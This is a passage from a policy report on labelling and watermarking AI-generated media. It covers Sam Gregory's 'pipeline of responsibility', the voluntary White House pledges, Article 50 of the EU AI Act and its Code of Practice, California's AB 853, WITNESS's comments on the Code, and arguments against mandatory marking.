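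The fewer people use the tool, the easier it is to identify one of them. If 2,000 people are filming in the area and one in 100 uses that tool, the state has 20 suspects, and knowing which organisations work there may leave only one. Locations and timestamps from months of published work can also narrow the list, even when no single file reveals much.

Cryptography may help with part of this. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) explores ways to sign media anonymously or under a pseudonym. One aim is to let a photographer show that she works for a news agency without the agency being able to tell which photographer she is, so that no government can force it to name her. But an anonymous signature does little to protect her identity if the recipe names a tool that hardly anyone else has.

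The public recipe should therefore be fairly general. Viewers of the phone video need to know that the voice is synthetic and which seconds it covers, but not the name and version of the program that made it. A forensic analyst might need those details, so the filmmaker could keep the full record and share it with an investigator she trusts.

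## Who must act: developers, platforms, voluntary pledges and the EU AI Act

A record of how a file was made reaches viewers only if someone creates it, nobody removes it along the way, and the last program to handle the file displays it. Different companies usually control these steps, so Gregory asked Congress to think of AI governance as a "pipeline of responsibility", with duties for everyone from the developers of AI models to the platforms that distribute the results.

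### Five groups

Gregory's Senate statement names five groups in the pipeline. His testimony, written answers and later article contain most of what he would ask of them, though he didn't give each group a list of tasks.

| Group | What Gregory wants from it |
|---|---|
| Those who research and build foundation models, the large models on which other products run | Test and document the models, accept outside audits, and consider building marks into the model or its training data |
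| Companies that sell generative AI tools | Mark the output in a way that other companies' software can read, without recording who the user is by default |
| People who create synthetic media | Help to keep the marks in place |
| Publishers and platforms | Preserve the marks, tell viewers about them, and favour authentic material over a flood of AI content |
| People who view or use synthetic media privately | Treat the information as one signal among several when deciding what to question |

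Viewers have the least control over the risks of generative AI, and Gregory cited the Federal Trade Commission's point that consumers cannot deal with most of them on their own.

When Senator Brian Schatz asked what role platforms should play, Gregory warned against leaving the job to them, even though they are better placed to do it. Detection at scale is unreliable. Platforms can read a mark only if the toolmaker added one in a format they recognise, and in 2023 no shared format was in wide use.

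So a failure at one point wastes the work done at the others. Suppose 80 per cent of AI videos come from tools that mark them, 80 per cent of those marks survive editing, and platforms show viewers a notice for 80 per cent of the marks that remain. Only about half the videos would reach viewers with a notice. Even if platforms showed a notice for every remaining mark, the figure would be 64 per cent.

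Sharing responsibility this widely lets each group blame another. For example, a toolmaker can say it added the mark while a platform says the mark arrived damaged. Gregory wants "firm responsibility" throughout the pipeline, but settling who must answer for a missing mark takes a very specific agreement or a law, not just a list of groups.

### Voluntary pledges

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to develop and deploy ways for people to tell whether audio or visual content was AI-generated, using "robust provenance, watermarking, or both". They also agreed to work with other companies and standards bodies on a common technical framework. This part of the pledge didn't cover text, and it allowed each company to use either provenance or watermarking alone.

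Gregory told the Senate that the pledges were part of a significant trend towards a pipeline approach, along with a similar promise by signatories to a voluntary EU code on disinformation. But he told WIRED that watermarks would not give people a simple yes or no, and he urged Congress to go beyond voluntary approaches. He seems to have thought that the pledges were progress but that people shouldn't rely on them.

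Sora 2 was a good test of the voluntary pledges two years later. OpenAI had built the model, offered the tool and launched the social app, so it controlled more of the pipeline than most companies do. It arguably kept its promise by adding visible watermarks and C2PA metadata, though neither reliably stayed with the videos. Gregory concluded that the engineering investment and leadership from OpenAI and other technology companies was "nowhere near enough". He gave no spending figures, so this is best read as a judgment of results. That judgment is fair, because a company can keep a promise to add marks without doing much to ensure that people later see them.

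### A right to know, but no blanket rule

Ramayya Krishnan, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University who testified beside Gregory in September 2023, wanted Congress to require watermarks and a matching detection tool for both closed and open-source models. Gregory was more cautious, and wrote that legislators should avoid "a blanket requirement for compulsory disclosure of audiovisual AI". He did affirm that people have a right to know when content is substantively AI-based and to be told, with regular reminders, when they are talking to a chatbot.

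Gregory gave that warning in an answer about labels for public safety information. He feared that a government could stretch "public safety" to restrict speech, discourage whistleblowers or justify surveillance. He had told the senators that the threat of synthetic media had already prompted governments to pass laws suppressing dissent, and he cited China's rule-making on deepfakes as a sign of this trend.

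By 2025, Gregory was asking for more than voluntary action. He criticised the companies' investment, wrote that "policymakers can make this investment mandatory", and praised two laws, Article 50 of the EU AI Act and California's AB 853.

AB 853, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, extends an earlier California law on marking AI content to platforms, model-hosting websites and device makers. As signed, it requires large platforms, from 2027, to check uploads for provenance data, show users what they find and stop knowingly removing that data. Websites that host AI models for download may not knowingly offer ones that fail to add the required disclosures. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must give users the option of recording provenance. The law is close to Gregory's proposal, which gives toolmakers and platforms duties but lets people filming real events choose whether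 to record provenance.

Gregory's 2023 and 2025 positions are mostly consistent. His earlier warnings were mainly about rules that would require every person who uses AI to announce it, and a law can require companies to build marking into their products without doing that. In 2023, however, he said that disclosure of AI content could be a legal requirement "in certain cases", whereas Article 50 requires machine-readable marks on most of what generative AI systems produce, and by his definitions these marks are an indirect form of disclosure. His 2025 article doesn't mention the earlier warnings. Most likely, he had come to accept broad machine-readable marking, as long as it doesn't identify anyone, while still wanting visible labels only where they help.

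### What Article 50 requires

The AI Act divides the work between providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them.

Providers must make sure that synthetic audio, images, video and text carry a detectable, machine-readable mark. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. The duty doesn't apply where a system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's input. This exception resembles Gregory's idea that people have a right to know when content is *substantively* AI-based. A separate rule requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot.

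Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which under the Act include realistic fake places, objects and events as well as people. They must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Obvious satire, fiction and art still need a disclosure, but only one that doesn't spoil the work. The notice must be clear and given no later than when people first encounter the content.

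If a campaign group uses a commercial video generator to make a realistic clip of a minister accepting a bribe, Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires the company behind the generator to mark the file and the group to tell viewers that the clip is artificial. The article doesn't require the social platform that carries the clip to keep or display the mark. A private individual who made the same clip as a hobby wouldn't have to label it either, because the Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers.

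These rules took effect on 2 August 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Generative AI systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, and Jarovsky (2026) noted the end of that grace period the same day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. It is therefore too early to know how strictly the authorities will enforce the duty.

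The European Commission has also written guidelines on who and what Article 50 covers. It approved their content on 20 July, but its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that they would apply only after formal adoption, once translations were ready. By November, the page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offered translations and described the guidelines as adopted. They are not binding, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

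### What the Code of Practice adds

The words "effective" and "robust" are hard for an engineer to work from. The Commission's AI Office appointed six independent experts to turn them into practical measures, and more than 187 participants from industry, civil society and elsewhere took part in the process. The resulting *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) appeared on 10 June 2026.

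Signing the Code is voluntary, but complying with Article 50 is mandatory for everyone it covers. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign must persuade national authorities one by one that its own methods are good enough, so companies have a considerable incentive to sign.

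For images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs, Bontcheva and colleagues require both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short passages are exempt. This is the layered approach Gregory had recommended to Congress, except that the mandatory metadata need only record whether AI generated or manipulated the content.

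The Code also addresses his complaint that ordinary people can't be expected to try one detector after another. Signatories must offer a detection tool for their marks, generally for free. The public must be able to use the tool if they may see the content, although companies may for now restrict text detectors to verified experts such as journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. Permitted methods include a "signpost", which is a publicly readable mark in the content that indicates which detector to use, and a shared detector run by a group of companies.

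The marks are supposed to survive cropping, compression, screenshots and paraphrasing, as far as is technically feasible. But there are no recognised benchmarks yet, so companies will test their marks against internal ones and report the results if authorities ask. Depending on how determined they are, regulators could press companies on weak results or accept almost any documented effort.

Deployers who sign must use a label built around the letters "AI", either the free EU icon or an equivalent. Viewers must be able to notice it without clicking. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage a second layer that says what AI changed, such as a face. For audio, they require a short spoken disclaimer at the start or another recognisable sound that the public has been taught to understand. A disclaimer heard only at the start is easily lost when someone clips the recording.

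According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed by 18 November 2026, up from about 190 at the end of July. They include five of the seven companies that made the White House pledges (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The other two, Amazon and Inflection, are not on the list, and neither are xAI, Midjourney and Adobe. Absence from the list doesn't necessarily mean a company opposes disclosure, since Adobe was an early adopter of C2PA. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with Article 50.

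### What WITNESS wanted from the Code

WITNESS took part in the drafting and commented on every version. Its submissions are the organisation's work and shouldn't be attributed to Gregory, although he was still its executive director when the final Code came out.

WITNESS's *Privacy-First Transparency* (2026), by Bruna Martins dos Santos and Jacobo Castellanos, responded to the first draft. Some participants had argued that layered marking was infeasible or outside the scope of the law, but Martins dos Santos and Castellanos replied that Google, Adobe and OpenAI already had products that did it. They objected that the draft did not mention privacy, and asked that markings contain no personally identifiable information by default. They also wanted one interactive icon that people could open for details, because they doubted that viewers or deployers could reliably tell "AI-generated" from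 "AI-assisted".

The final text moved some way towards what WITNESS had asked for. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies to add richer metadata but tell them to leave out privacy-sensitive information. If a user asks for it to be included, or it is strictly necessary, companies should preferably store it separately from the AI disclosure. Detection services must not keep copies of the files people submit. The main label is a single "AI" mark, though the EU icon also comes in variants. Other participants may have asked for the same changes, so it's unclear how much of this was due to WITNESS.

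Just before the rules took effect, WITNESS (2026) called the Code real progress and welcomed its layered marking and free detection tools. WITNESS mainly objected that the Code requires only a "made by AI" flag and merely encourages a fuller record of where content came from and how it was changed. It had argued throughout for requiring that record, with privacy protections.

The text of the Code confirms this, since the name of the AI system, the time of generation and the type of edit are all optional. There is one partial exception, which WITNESS doesn't mention in its statement. If someone feeds a photograph with existing provenance metadata into a signatory's AI tool, the company must try to preserve that metadata in the output.

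Even that protection can be lost at the next upload, because platforms are only encouraged to preserve metadata. This seems the most serious gap for Gregory's pipeline. Two layers of marking will do little for people scrolling through a feed if the platform discards one and doesn't look for the other. AB 853 is stronger on this point, and a platform that builds the software it needs for California could use it in Europe too.

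WITNESS also objected that the Code only encourages developers of open-weight models to mark what their models produce. This gap is limited, because a company that sells an image generator built on an open-weight model is a provider and must mark the images, whoever made the model. The gap arises when a developer releases the model alone and someone runs it at home. Senator John Hickenlooper had mentioned a case in which someone removed image watermarks by changing a single line of open-source code. Gregory suggested in reply that lawmakers consider how to require the retention of watermarks "even in open source". Under the Code, developers who release systems and models with open-source licences need only advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata marks.

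WITNESS's remaining objections concern accountability. It wants public reporting and independent oversight by civil society, and it worries that the exemptions for edited journalism and satire could become loopholes. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so WITNESS will have another chance to press for changes.

### The case against mandates

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, opposes compulsory labelling of AI content. It argues that people can remove the marks, that those who want to deceive won't comply, and that a false or abusive image does harm whether or not AI made it. It would prefer laws aimed at the particular harms. Mike Masnick of Techdirt objects to the stigma that marks can create and thinks Anthropic's text watermark looks broader than the law requires.

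Some critics also claim that watermarking must make AI writing worse because it affects word choice. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, answered that quality suffers only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). She has a stake in the matter, but the Code does exempt very short texts.

The best reply to the Center is that a marking law applies to the companies that make AI tools, so it doesn't depend on the honesty of people who want to deceive. Many of those people will use a popular tool with its default settings. Marks also help with the much larger amount of AI content that is made without intent to deceive but that someone later shares as real.

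There is some evidence that a legal duty achieves more than a pledge. Anthropic and others adopted text watermarks because of the AI Act, three years after a White House pledge that had left text out. Google appears to have been watermarking Gemini's text already, so voluntary action was possible, but most of its competitors hadn't done the same.

This reply doesn't help with people who run unmarked models or strip the marks out. Nor does it help victims of sexual deepfakes, who are harmed even when the images are accurately labelled. WITNESS agrees with the Center on this point, and says that such cases need laws on removing the images and giving victims redress. On 2 December 2026, the day the grace period for marking ended, the EU also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €35 million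 or 7 per cent of turnover, more than twice the penalty for failing to mark.
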